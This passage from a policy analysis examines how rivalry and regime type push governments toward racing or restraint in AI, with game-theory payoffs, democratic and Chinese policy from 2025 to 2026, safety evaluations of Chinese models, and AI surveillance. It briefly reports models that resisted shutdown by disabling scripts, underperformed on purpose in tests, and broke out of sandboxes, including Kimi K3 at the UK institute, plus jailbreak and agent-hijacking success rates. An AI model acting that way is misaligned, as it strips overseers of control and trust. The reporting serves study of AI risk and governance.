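A government's AI policy depends on what it expects other governments to do, as well as on domestic pressure from voters and promises. A government that would rather be careful may still hurry if it believes a less careful state will otherwise develop advanced AI first. If this pressure from rivals is strong enough, it will hide any difference between what democracies and autocracies want. Of the five AI intentions, it affects pace and safety precautions most.

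### The racing game

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each either race towards superintelligent AI or pause to make it safe. If a state wins safely, it gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so when W is 1 the loser gets nothing. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, in which case both states lose C. The 15% comes from surveys of AI researchers. In the version with two well-informed enemies, a state that races while an equally capable rival pauses wins about 82% of the time.

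The table shows the expected payoffs when W and C are both 1, so losing control is as bad as winning is good. State A's payoff comes first.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.06, 0.57 |
| A races | 0.57, 0.06 | 0.28, 0.28 |

A does better to race whether B pauses (0.57 against 0.50) or races (0.28 against 0.06). B faces the same choice, so both race and get 0.28 each, although each would have got 0.50 if both had paused. These payoffs do not depend on how either state chooses its rulers.

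*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets the same result from a simpler payoff, a state's own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Any state that pauses alone becomes less secure. But this payoff leaves out disasters, so fear of disaster could never make a state pause. Roussel and colleagues include disasters, which makes it possible to work out what a more cautious state would have to want.

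### What a democracy would have to want

In this version of the game, when two states are equal, a state whose rival pauses does better to pause if C > 2.6W − 1, and a state whose rival races does better to pause if C > 9.9W − 1. With W at 1, this gives three outcomes.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Best reply if the rival pauses | Best reply if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Race | Race |
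| 1.6 to 8.9 | Pause | Race |
| Above 8.9 | Pause | Pause |

Suppose a democracy's voters make its government fear disaster three times as much as it values winning, while its rival still weighs the two equally (C = 1). The rival races whatever the democracy does. The democracy expects a payoff of −0.19 if it pauses and −0.03 if it races, so it races too. It would pause alone only if it feared disaster about nine times as much as it valued winning. The American polls show that most people think AI is moving too fast, but not that their fear is anywhere near that strong.

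A democracy might also pause because losing matters less to it. With C at 1, it would pause regardless of what its rival did if W were below about 0.2, meaning that it expected to keep more than about four fifths of the prize if the rival won. An American government might believe this about a British lead in AI. It is unlikely to believe it about a Chinese one, particularly if it accepts Amodei's view that autocracies would use powerful AI to dominate others. Regime type therefore affects the game through the rival's regime. The more firmly a democracy believes that autocracies have bad intentions, the higher its W and the stronger its reason to race.

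*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the beliefs that push governments towards the top row of the table. People who hold the "dominance doctrine" expect AI to take over AI research, so that even a small lead grows until nobody can close it and the leader can easily disable its opponents' defences. They also expect the leader to keep control of its AI. A government that listened to them would race. A second group agrees about the speed and power of the technology but expects humanity to lose control of it, and a government that listened to this group might pause. Both groups have prominent members in democracies.

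Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, so a stable pause may be closer than people assume. Most of their evidence on governments dates from 2023 and 2024. It includes the declaration on AI risk that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in Britain, the founding of national AI safety institutes, and the American executive order that Trump later revoked. They acknowledge that a governing party facing an election may make short-term choices that hurt the country in the long run.

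Some experimental evidence suggests that people in a race respond more to each other than to the danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired participants and had each choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their risk of a setback. Neither raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% nor participants' attitudes to risk made a significant difference to how often they chose Unsafe. But the odds that a participant chose Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just done so.

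Fernández Domingos and Han found this last result in an exploratory analysis of 338 people, after their preregistered hypotheses failed. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a state that lost control of its AI would harm its rival too. Still, if attitudes to risk matter so little in a race, a state's political system may also matter less than its rival's last move.

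### Democratic governments in 2025

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign the closing statement, while about sixty other countries, including China, signed it. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) recounts that Vice President JD Vance complained there of "hand-wringing about safety". The refusals and China's signature are all weak evidence about precautions, because the statement was a non-binding text on AI ethics. The British government also had a different objection from Vance's, which was that the statement was too vague on global governance and did too little about national security.

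The G7 is probably the nearest thing to an existing coalition of democracies for AI, and it has moved away from caution. Four of its members are liberal democracies and three are electoral democracies. In 2023 they agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that asked AI developers to test for biological threats and for models that could copy themselves. Kraus found that the word "safety" never appears in their June 2025 statement on AI. A document about prosperity can be expected to focus on benefits, but this one also leaves out AI-enabled biological threats and deepfake fraud. The main risks it raises are strain on power grids and missing out on the technology.

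The following month the White House published its AI Action Plan, which says AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". The plan covers some AI risks, but says too many international efforts have called for burdensome regulation. At an event called "Winning the AI Race", Trump promised that the United States would add at least as much electric capacity as China, and he signed an order to speed up environmental permits for data centres. Rivalry also weakens the case for domestic rules. Amodei, who supports binding regulation, told ChinaTalk in early 2025 that opponents of American AI legislation were "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down.

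The European Commission withdrew a planned directive on liability for harm caused by AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for pausing the rollout of the EU's AI Act. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring and policing, by up to 16 months.

Kraus attributes the shift partly to the Trump administration, which lobbied against the AI Act, and partly to competition with China, pressure from industry and AI's commercial success. These causes are hard to separate, but France changed its position before Trump's election. It had proposed extending the AI Act to general-purpose models, but 18 months later, in late 2023, it joined Germany and Italy in calling for the developers of these models to regulate themselves. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million, and one of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned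 that the Act could kill the company. France now had its own company in the race, and that company's main competitors were American, so rivalry between democracies can also weaken precautions.

### The June 2026 access order

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest frontier models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, though not to slow AI development. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered foreigners living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees, and Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for everyone.

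The government gave no details of its concern, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. The company replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe models, but under a transparent process set out in law.

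The order applied to allies and adversaries alike. The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) lists the six G7 members other than the United States (Canada, France, Germany, the UK, Japan and Italy) among the countries affected. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute also lost access, although it had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release. *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the UK and the EU lobbied for exemptions.

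Two weeks after the order, the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026). *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes them as a small group of American cybersecurity firms. The department lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. The department can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic doesn't meet its commitments or circumstances change.

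The episode is evidence that the American government will take precautions at a high cost to one of its leading AI companies. But the order restricted access by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the same trick to get around the safeguards, so the order was better suited to keeping a powerful model in American hands than to preventing its misuse.

Other democracies had more reason to doubt the United States as a partner. Cameron Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, argues that the embargo marked allies as adversaries. He compares it to Edward Snowden's 2013 revelations of how widely the United States spied on foreigners' internet traffic, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. The embargo also undercut the Action Plan's goal of persuading the world to adopt American AI. Within a few weeks, Kerry writes,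 the administration went from opposing any regulation of AI, to a voluntary review of new models lasting up to 30 days, to effectively shutting down the most advanced ones. A partner would have struggled to infer a stable intention from this sequence.

French politicians as far apart as the centrist Gabriel Attal and the far-right leader Jordan Bardella called for AI sovereignty, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). Kerry counts 46 countries putting public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects. Most will never reach the frontier, but any that do will add a competitor to the race. Roussel and colleagues expect a stable pause to be harder with more players.

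### Signs of restraint

The strongest evidence against the claim that rivalry leads democracies to race is the EU's AI Act. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide revenue. The Commission's proposed delay did not change these dates. Because the rules apply to American companies that sell in Europe, they restrain other countries' developers more than the EU's own, and the EU gives up less speed than the United States would with the same rules. But the EU has kept the rules despite American pressure and its own fear of falling behind.

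In the United States, restraint has mostly been voluntary. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies may choose their auditors before anyone has decided what the auditors should check. The Accord could still ease the race between American companies, because each knows that its main domestic competitors have accepted the same duties, but it does not address the race with China.

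OpenAI has also shown that a developer can pause briefly. It suspended some training for two weeks in August, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). After a research model gained limited internet access, OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). These pauses are more evidence about a company's precautions than about a government's, and they were short enough that OpenAI lost little of its competitive position.

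Britain now wants states to slow down together. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the UK Prime Minister's Office sets out Andy Burnham's call for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that he wants international principles before a dedicated British AI law. A state in the middle row of the second table, willing to hold back only if others do, would behave this way. Britain also gives up little by calling for an agreement until it accepts a binding rule itself.

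The table shows how much conduct varies among democracies, and sometimes within one government.

| Country | V-Dem class, end of 2025 | Steps towards speed | Steps towards caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Electoral democracy | AI Action Plan; refused to sign in Paris | White House Accord; June 2026 order |
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | Refused to sign in Paris; repeatedly delayed an AI bill | AI Security Institute; call for human control |
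| France | Liberal democracy | Opposed binding rules for general-purpose models in 2023 | Proposed such rules earlier; the AI Act applies there |
| Japan | Liberal democracy | 2025 law to promote AI research and use | Led the G7's work on its 2023 code of conduct |
| South Korea | Liberal democracy | AI law that commentators called friendlier to innovation than the EU's | Hosted the 2024 AI summit; set up a safety institute |

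The liberal democracies have not clearly been more cautious than the electoral ones. EU membership is a better guide than V-Dem class to which of these countries have binding rules for frontier models. France has such rules largely because the EU adopted them over France's objections, and the same rules apply in Hungary, an electoral autocracy.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

Supporters of a democratic lead accept that a close race is dangerous and want to widen the lead. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that time making its systems safe. He prefers export controls to faster American development because controls widen the gap by slowing China, whereas faster development leaves less time to be careful. He presented this as a guess and admitted it might prove futile.

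The racing game partly supports him. Suppose W and C are still 1, but one state is so far ahead that it would win 95% of the time if both raced. Its expected payoff is now 0.78 if it pauses and 0.66 if it races, even though its rival keeps racing. Pausing cuts the chance that someone loses control of AI from 15% to about 3%. A selfish state with a large enough lead would therefore slow down.

Real leads have been much smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that in early December the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. If that is the true gap, a six-month pause would leave the United States three months behind. American companies have stronger models that they have not released, but Chinese companies may too.

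It is also unclear when a leading state would feel secure enough to pause. Anthropic rejects the race metaphor because the competition has no finish line, and it expects an advantage in computing power to keep growing into a lasting lead. If so, the leading state gives up part of a growing advantage with every month it spends on safety. The United States was ahead throughout 2025, and its main response was the Action Plan. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, being ahead made players less likely to choose Unsafe if both players had just chosen Safe, though this result was barely significant. The effect seemed to disappear among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, so those who get ahead by neglecting safety may continue to neglect it.

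Tegmark objects that trying to win sets off the race it is supposed to make safer. He also thinks that nobody is close to knowing how to control such systems, so the winner could still lose everything. On this view, a six-month pause would help little unless researchers could solve the control problem in that time.

The evidence on whether an American lead provokes China is mixed. Anthropic points out that Beijing began its largest programmes to build up a chip industry years before the export controls, so China did not need them as a reason to compete. But American advances do cause alarm in China. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst compared China to someone still sharpening swords while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. Chinese advances cause alarm in America too. A prominent Trump donor called the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January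 2025 "AI's Sputnik moment".

Chinese readers also have reasons to doubt that a democratic lead would protect them. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), Yao Xu and Guo Borui note that Amodei would ban fully autonomous weapons only for domestic use. They argue that a policy truly aimed at human safety would extend the ban abroad, and they see his coalition partly as an attempt to win favour with the Trump administration.

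### The choices open to an excluded rival

According to Belfield, a rival that cannot win must submit, reach an agreement or escalate. Its choices are this limited only once the lead is very large, because a rival a few months behind can also keep racing. Escalation could range from sanctions and espionage to blockades and military strikes. The danger may be greater while a coalition is still building that lead than afterwards, because the rival can see its chance of catching up disappear.

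Belfield thinks a joint project would frighten a rival less than an American one, since a president would struggle to secretly persuade allies and companies to support a surprise attack. The June 2026 order weakens this reassurance, because Washington cut off its closest allies without warning and they could do little except lobby to get their access back.

An agreement has to offer the rival more than it expects from racing. In the example with a 95% leader, the state behind would agree to a mutual pause only if W were below about 0.4, that is, if it expected to keep more than about 60% of the value of winning. Amadori and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind by the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept limits on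 its own AI.

China's leaders would have to believe that promise after the coalition had denied them chips for years. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei hopes a democratic lead would create an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Communist Party lost power that year, so the Chinese Communist Party could reasonably conclude that it would lose power too if it accepted American dominance. It would then have reason to escalate unless an agreement protected its rule, and a coalition founded on democracy would find that kind of guarantee hardest to give.

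## Why authoritarian governments restrain or accelerate AI

Autocratic rulers have to protect themselves at home as well as against foreign rivals. Voters cannot easily remove them, so they watch for coups, revolts and anything else that might escape their control. Advanced AI could escape their control, so they have reason to handle it carefully, but they also have reason to want it soon because they could use it to find and silence opponents. The table lists the main pressures on an autocracy and the AI intentions each one affects.

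| Pressure on the rulers | Likely effect | Intentions affected |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of systems they cannot control | More caution | Safety precautions, pace |
| Power to halt companies quickly | Faster change in either direction | Pace, safety precautions, keeping agreements |
| Usefulness of AI for surveillance and censorship | More speed in some kinds of AI | Repression at home, pace |
| Weak outside scrutiny | Less caution, better-hidden cheating | Safety precautions, keeping agreements |
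| Military ambition | More speed | Military use, pace |

### Fear of losing control

These pressures could balance out either way. Suppose a new AI system is worth b to a ruler, and there is a chance s that it will escape control and cost the ruler K. The ruler depends on officials and company managers for warnings, and they report only a share h of the risk. A ruler who believes them will stop the system if

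hsK > b.

In a hypothetical example, a system's benefit to the ruler (b) is 6, the probability of a loss (s) is 0.1 and the loss (K) is 100, so the true expected loss is 10. The ruler stops the system if subordinates report the whole risk but continues if they report half of it, because the expected loss then looks like 5, which is less than the benefit. Autocracy probably raises K, since fallen dictators often lose their freedom or their lives. But it also raises b, because the system helps to control the population, and it lowers the share of the risk that subordinates report (h), because people who bring a dictator bad news may suffer for it.

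The Soviet nuclear industry is an example of a low h. A 1983 test at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania showed that inserting the control rods of a Chernobyl-type reactor could briefly increase its power. Nobody properly warned the operators at Chernobyl, where the flaw contributed to the explosion three years later. Soviet officials at first blamed the operators almost entirely. Democracies can also ignore warnings. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry blamed the 2011 Fukushima accident on collusion between the plant's owner, the regulator and the government. But the inquiry published that finding within 16 months of the accident, so other countries could learn from it.

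An autocracy can act fast once its leaders are worried. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group's initial public offering, which would have been the largest in history, two days before trading was due to begin. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, several Chinese AI companies switched off photo recognition in their chatbots to prevent cheating. The American order against Anthropic in June 2026 shows that a democracy can act just as quickly. However, Anthropic publicly disputed the government's reasoning, which would be much riskier for a Chinese company, and officials lifted the restrictions within three weeks.

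A partner can infer little about a government's intentions from its power to halt companies. That power would help the government carry out an AI agreement without waiting for a legislature, but it would also help a ruler who changed their mind, or a successor, to abandon the agreement quickly.

Military ambition is less specific to autocracies, but it is strong in China. According to Anthropic, Chinese strategists see AI as the way for their armed forces to catch up with and eventually overtake the American military. A state that believes this has a reason to develop AI quickly, even if its rulers are nervous about the technology.

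### China's binding rules

China began to regulate generative AI earlier than most countries, and largely for political reasons. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services have applied since August 2023 to companies that offer these services to the public. *China's AI Governance Ambitions and Their Implications for Free Expression* (Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama, 2025) explains that these companies must uphold "core socialist values" and restrict content that might subvert state power, incite secession or disrupt social order. The rules also cover training data, so in practice developers must exclude material that the Communist Party considers politically sensitive.

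A 2024 technical standard set out how companies should test their models against these duties. A company has to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. The first group of risks consists of violations of socialist values, and the others include discrimination, commercial misconduct and infringements of people's rights. None of the 31 specifically concerns biological weapons or loss of control over AI.

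The approval process can slow companies down. Baidu unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after it had approval. This counts as restraint, but the government mainly wanted to reduce the risk to its own authority.

Rules in force since September 2025 also require companies to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Users must be able to see the label, and files must also contain hidden data identifying the provider. The labels should help against fraud and fake videos, and they may also help the authorities trace who made something they dislike. Like the Interim Measures, the rules have little to do with catastrophic risk.

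The Interim Measures also exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. An AI system could therefore do dangerous research inside a laboratory without undergoing the tests required for public release. California's SB 53 gives officials less power to stop a release, but it requires developers to assess catastrophic risks, including those from their own internal use of a model.

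Chinese rules are starting to address these risks. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes joint guidelines from May 2026 on AI agents, which carry out tasks with much less supervision than chatbots. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. A senior foreign ministry official said in August that China was also speeding up research into broader AI legislation.

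China could probably extend its content exam to dangerous capabilities faster than the US Congress could pass a law, because it already has official filings, tests and the power to refuse a launch. But Beijing has had these tools since 2023 and has used them mainly on political content, so they are better evidence of repression than of safety precautions.

### The draft export controls

In October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malware, and restrict tools that use AI to find software vulnerabilities. The stated reason is that attackers could use them against critical infrastructure, defence industries and government systems.

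Other parts look more like an effort to protect a national asset. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the list includes technologies for models, agents and computing clusters. It covers deploying restricted models overseas but not access to them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers is exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing.

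The draft has the same ambiguity as the American access order of June 2026. Both use nationality or location to restrict who can obtain a dangerous capability, but neither stops the home country from developing it. A ban on exporting malware generators would help potential victims abroad, but Chinese agencies and contractors could still use the same tools. The draft is therefore moderate evidence of concern about misuse and almost no evidence of willingness to slow down.

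### Official warnings about advanced AI

China's official language about losing control of AI has become steadily stronger. The Straits Times traces it to a September 2024 safety framework, which said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A second version a year later described this happening after a sudden leap in intelligence. In July 2026 Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".

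The third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), came out in September. TC260 is a national standards committee, and it worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The framework says that AI is already showing a self-accelerating trend, as models learn to improve themselves, and that people need to watch whether its speed and direction will exceed human control. It also describes reported cases in which models:

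- resisted shutdown by changing or disabling the script that would have stopped them;
- noticed that they were in a test and deliberately performed worse;
- broke out of a restricted environment and into real systems outside it to improve a test score.

American safety researchers worry about these risks too, and describe them in much the same terms. The framework calls for work towards shared principles on catastrophic risk and for emergency response systems. But it also makes promoting AI innovation the "first priority" and recommends that regulators tolerate some errors in new technologies. It is guidance, and it sets no capability level at which a company would have to stop.

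The warning with the most political weight appeared two months later in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (Qing Yuan, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and could even threaten human survival.

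jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, jacquesthibs adds, and the essay does not call for slowing down.

The warning takes up one sentence of an essay that is mostly about cross-border risks, the gap between rich and poor countries, and slow, fragmented governance. One paragraph criticises unnamed states for imposing unilateral export controls and forming club-like "small circles" outside the United Nations. Qing Yuan blames these practices for the lack of progress on military AI and joint risk assessment. The essay's practical proposals start with the least sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster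 relief. An outsider could reasonably suspect that the warning is partly an argument for global rules that would weaken the American lead.

There is some reason to doubt that Beijing only wanted to impress foreigners. The essay was written in Chinese for party officials, and frightening them about AI works against the government's campaign to get everyone to use it. By Jervis's standard, though, the essay doesn't show that the leadership meant what it said, because a government planning to race could have published the same essay. Better evidence would be an action that such a government would be unwilling to take, such as delaying a model or opening a laboratory to inspectors.

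Other statements favour speed. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a safety report from a government research institute, describes the State Council's August 2025 "AI+" plan as a systematic drive to spread AI throughout society. The plan's targets include a usage rate above 70% for AI agents and smart devices by 2027. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) finds that Chinese policymakers largely regard AI as powerful but governable.

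Beijing has also dismissed some American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering", according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). Thorbecke reports a remark by Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, that Chinese developers might need to speed up before they could feel the risks that American companies were debating. The remark suggests that some of China's calm about these risks may come from being behind rather than from recklessness. It also implies that Chinese developers would become cautious only once they had dangerous models.

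Leading companies do not seem to have taken the official warnings as a reason to stop. Jacquesthibs notes that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". This is the trend that the September framework says people should watch. A government that can stop a share sale in two days could also stop such a project, but so far it has let these companies describe their plans in public.

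### Safety tests of Chinese models

The evidence on what Chinese developers do, as opposed to what officials say, comes mostly from the United States. Anthropic's *2028* paper relies on two second-hand figures, that 3 of 13 laboratories had published safety results and that a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of malicious requests. The laboratory count describes 2025, so it is at least a year out of date, and it doesn't cover tests that companies ran but kept private.

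The DeepSeek figure comes from NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published on September 30, 2025. CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluated three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The 94% applies to R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, when testers used a common jailbreak. Agents built on that model were also 12 times as likely as those built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their work.

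CAISI evaluated Chinese models because the White House AI Action Plan instructed it to, and the commerce secretary presented the results as proof that "American AI dominates". Its staff may have been scrupulous, but they work for a government that wanted to find a gap between American and Chinese models. Later tests by others give the results some support. *Security Stress Test*, by the research group FAR.AI, found that DeepSeek's newer V4-Pro refused every direct harmful request, but simple attacks got past its safeguards 98% to 100% of the time, and one publicly available jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged. Anthropic cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was far less likely than American frontier models to refuse requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

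The Chinese record is mixed, though. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) tested what was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The table gives its main safety results.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Openly malicious hacking requests | Refused most, even with a public jailbreak |
| Ten tasks that involved building working software exploits | Never refused |
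| Sensitive biological questions | Answered fewer than other Chinese models, but many more than American ones |
| Public attacks designed to hijack an AI agent | None succeeded |

So one Chinese company had made real progress on resisting jailbreaks within a year of the DeepSeek result, under the same government. Such large differences between companies make it hard to treat the 94% as a fact about autocracy. Z.ai still published no results of its own on safeguards, hacking or agent security. It had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in 2024, which committed companies to publishing safety frameworks. In a 2025 review, METR, an American evaluation group, found twelve companies with such frameworks, none of them Chinese.

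These safeguards matter less in open-weight models because users can remove them. TC260's framework acknowledges this and adds that the developer cannot update every copy after release. It also objects that outsiders cannot easily audit the safety systems of closed models, which is a fair criticism of the American approach.

Beijing nevertheless encourages open release. In *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系* ("The world urgently needs to improve AI governance faster"), written for the state news agency Xinhua, 张晓茹 (Zhang Xiaoru, 2026) calls open-source AI the common wealth of humanity and credits models such as DeepSeek with making the technology cheaper for developing countries. That may well be true, but open release also helps Chinese companies that have too few chips to serve the whole world from their own data centres.

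### Moonshot's filtered model

The best recent example of Chinese restraint is Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Beijing company Moonshot announced in October 2026. Baptista reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the model's training data and from the simulated tasks it practised on. The company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

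Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while a similar version without the filtering scored 90.5%. The previous model had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The filtering therefore reduced the gain by about a sixth, from 57.5 points to 48, and Moonshot then published the weights of a model that was still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

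Filtering the training data has a clear advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because a user who strips out the refusals can recover whatever the model knows but must train it further to add what it never learned. Filtering also sacrificed little commercial value, because Moonshot kept general coding skills. Kimi's own blog reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 58.2% and just behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

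It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the Chinese government. The announcement came a week after the draft export controls, which would restrict some tools of this kind, so Moonshot may have been anticipating them. It may also have been concerned about its reputation, because two months earlier its Kimi K3 had got around a sandbox (an isolated test environment) at the UK's AI Security Institute. Even if Beijing played no part, the decision shows that a company in a closed autocracy can give up some capability for safety without an order from a court, a legislature or voters.

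### Surveillance tools and who misuses them

Regime type should predict repression better than any other intention, but the first attempt to compare countries had a surprising result. For *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment built an index of 176 countries covering three kinds of system: "smart city" platforms, facial recognition and AI-assisted policing. At least 75 were using one or more of them. He sorted the countries into much the same four classes as V-Dem.

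| Class | Share using AI surveillance in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Liberal democracy | 51% |
| Electoral democracy | 41% |
| Electoral autocracy | 41% |
| Closed autocracy | 37% |

In 2019, a government's ownership of AI surveillance tools was, on its own, weak evidence that it was a liberal democracy rather than a closed autocracy, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. This is probably because rich countries can afford the systems, and many rich countries are democracies. Forty of the fifty largest military spenders used AI surveillance.

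Feldstein's index recorded whether a government had AI surveillance technology but did not separate lawful uses from abuses. He thought autocracies were more prone to abuse it, but his percentages cannot show that. They are also seven years old, and many more governments must have the technology now. The index is still useful as a warning against inferring a government's intentions from the technology it has.

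Better evidence on use comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and colleagues, 2023) matched records of local unrest with nearly three million government procurement contracts. After unrest, local authorities bought more facial recognition AI. The purchases also seem to have reduced later unrest. Weather that usually brings people out to protest led to less unrest in places that had already bought more of the technology.

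Beraja and colleagues also found that companies with these contracts went on to produce more software for both government and commercial customers, and were more likely to export. Repression can therefore speed up AI development as well as benefit from it, but this finding applies only to a particular kind of AI. Facial recognition companies gained from police video that nobody else had, whereas a frontier language model needs vast computing power and a wide range of text, some of which censorship removes.

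*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by the same economists, examines which countries buy these systems. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than others to import facial recognition from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. They were not disproportionately likely to import American AI, or other advanced technologies from China. Because these governments favored this technology in particular, and did so especially during unrest, the pattern is much stronger evidence of repressive intentions than Feldstein's count. The imports also coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' institutions, although the data cannot establish that the technology caused it.

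Democracies and authoritarian states may differ more in how their courts respond to police use of AI than in what their police buy. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for theft after facial recognition software wrongly matched his driving licence photo to a shop video. He sued, and in a 2024 settlement the police agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone. In 2019, Moscow police used facial recognition to find and arrest Nikolay Glukhin, who had travelled on the metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed activist. The Russian courts upheld his fine. He won at the European Court of Human Rights in 2023, but by then Russia had left the system that would have obliged it to comply.

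Democratic governments may still want to use AI against critics. In March 2025, Axios reported that the US State Department was using AI to search foreign students' social media accounts for signs of support for Hamas, so it could cancel their visas. That September, a federal judge ruled that the administration's policy of arresting and deporting foreign academics for pro-Palestinian speech violated the Constitution. For a partner, the case is better evidence of how strongly the US government is constrained than of whether its intentions are good.

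Comparisons of AI speech rules also match the expected ranking at the extremes. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama report a study of the United States, the European Union, Brazil, South Korea, India and China, in which the United States protected free expression in AI best and China worst, far behind the rest. India, which V-Dem classes as an electoral autocracy, was therefore much closer to the democracies than to China. The study also criticised vague European duties to reduce "negative effects on society" and a White House order on "woke AI", so democracies also put pressure on what a model may say.

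### Russia and the Gulf monarchies

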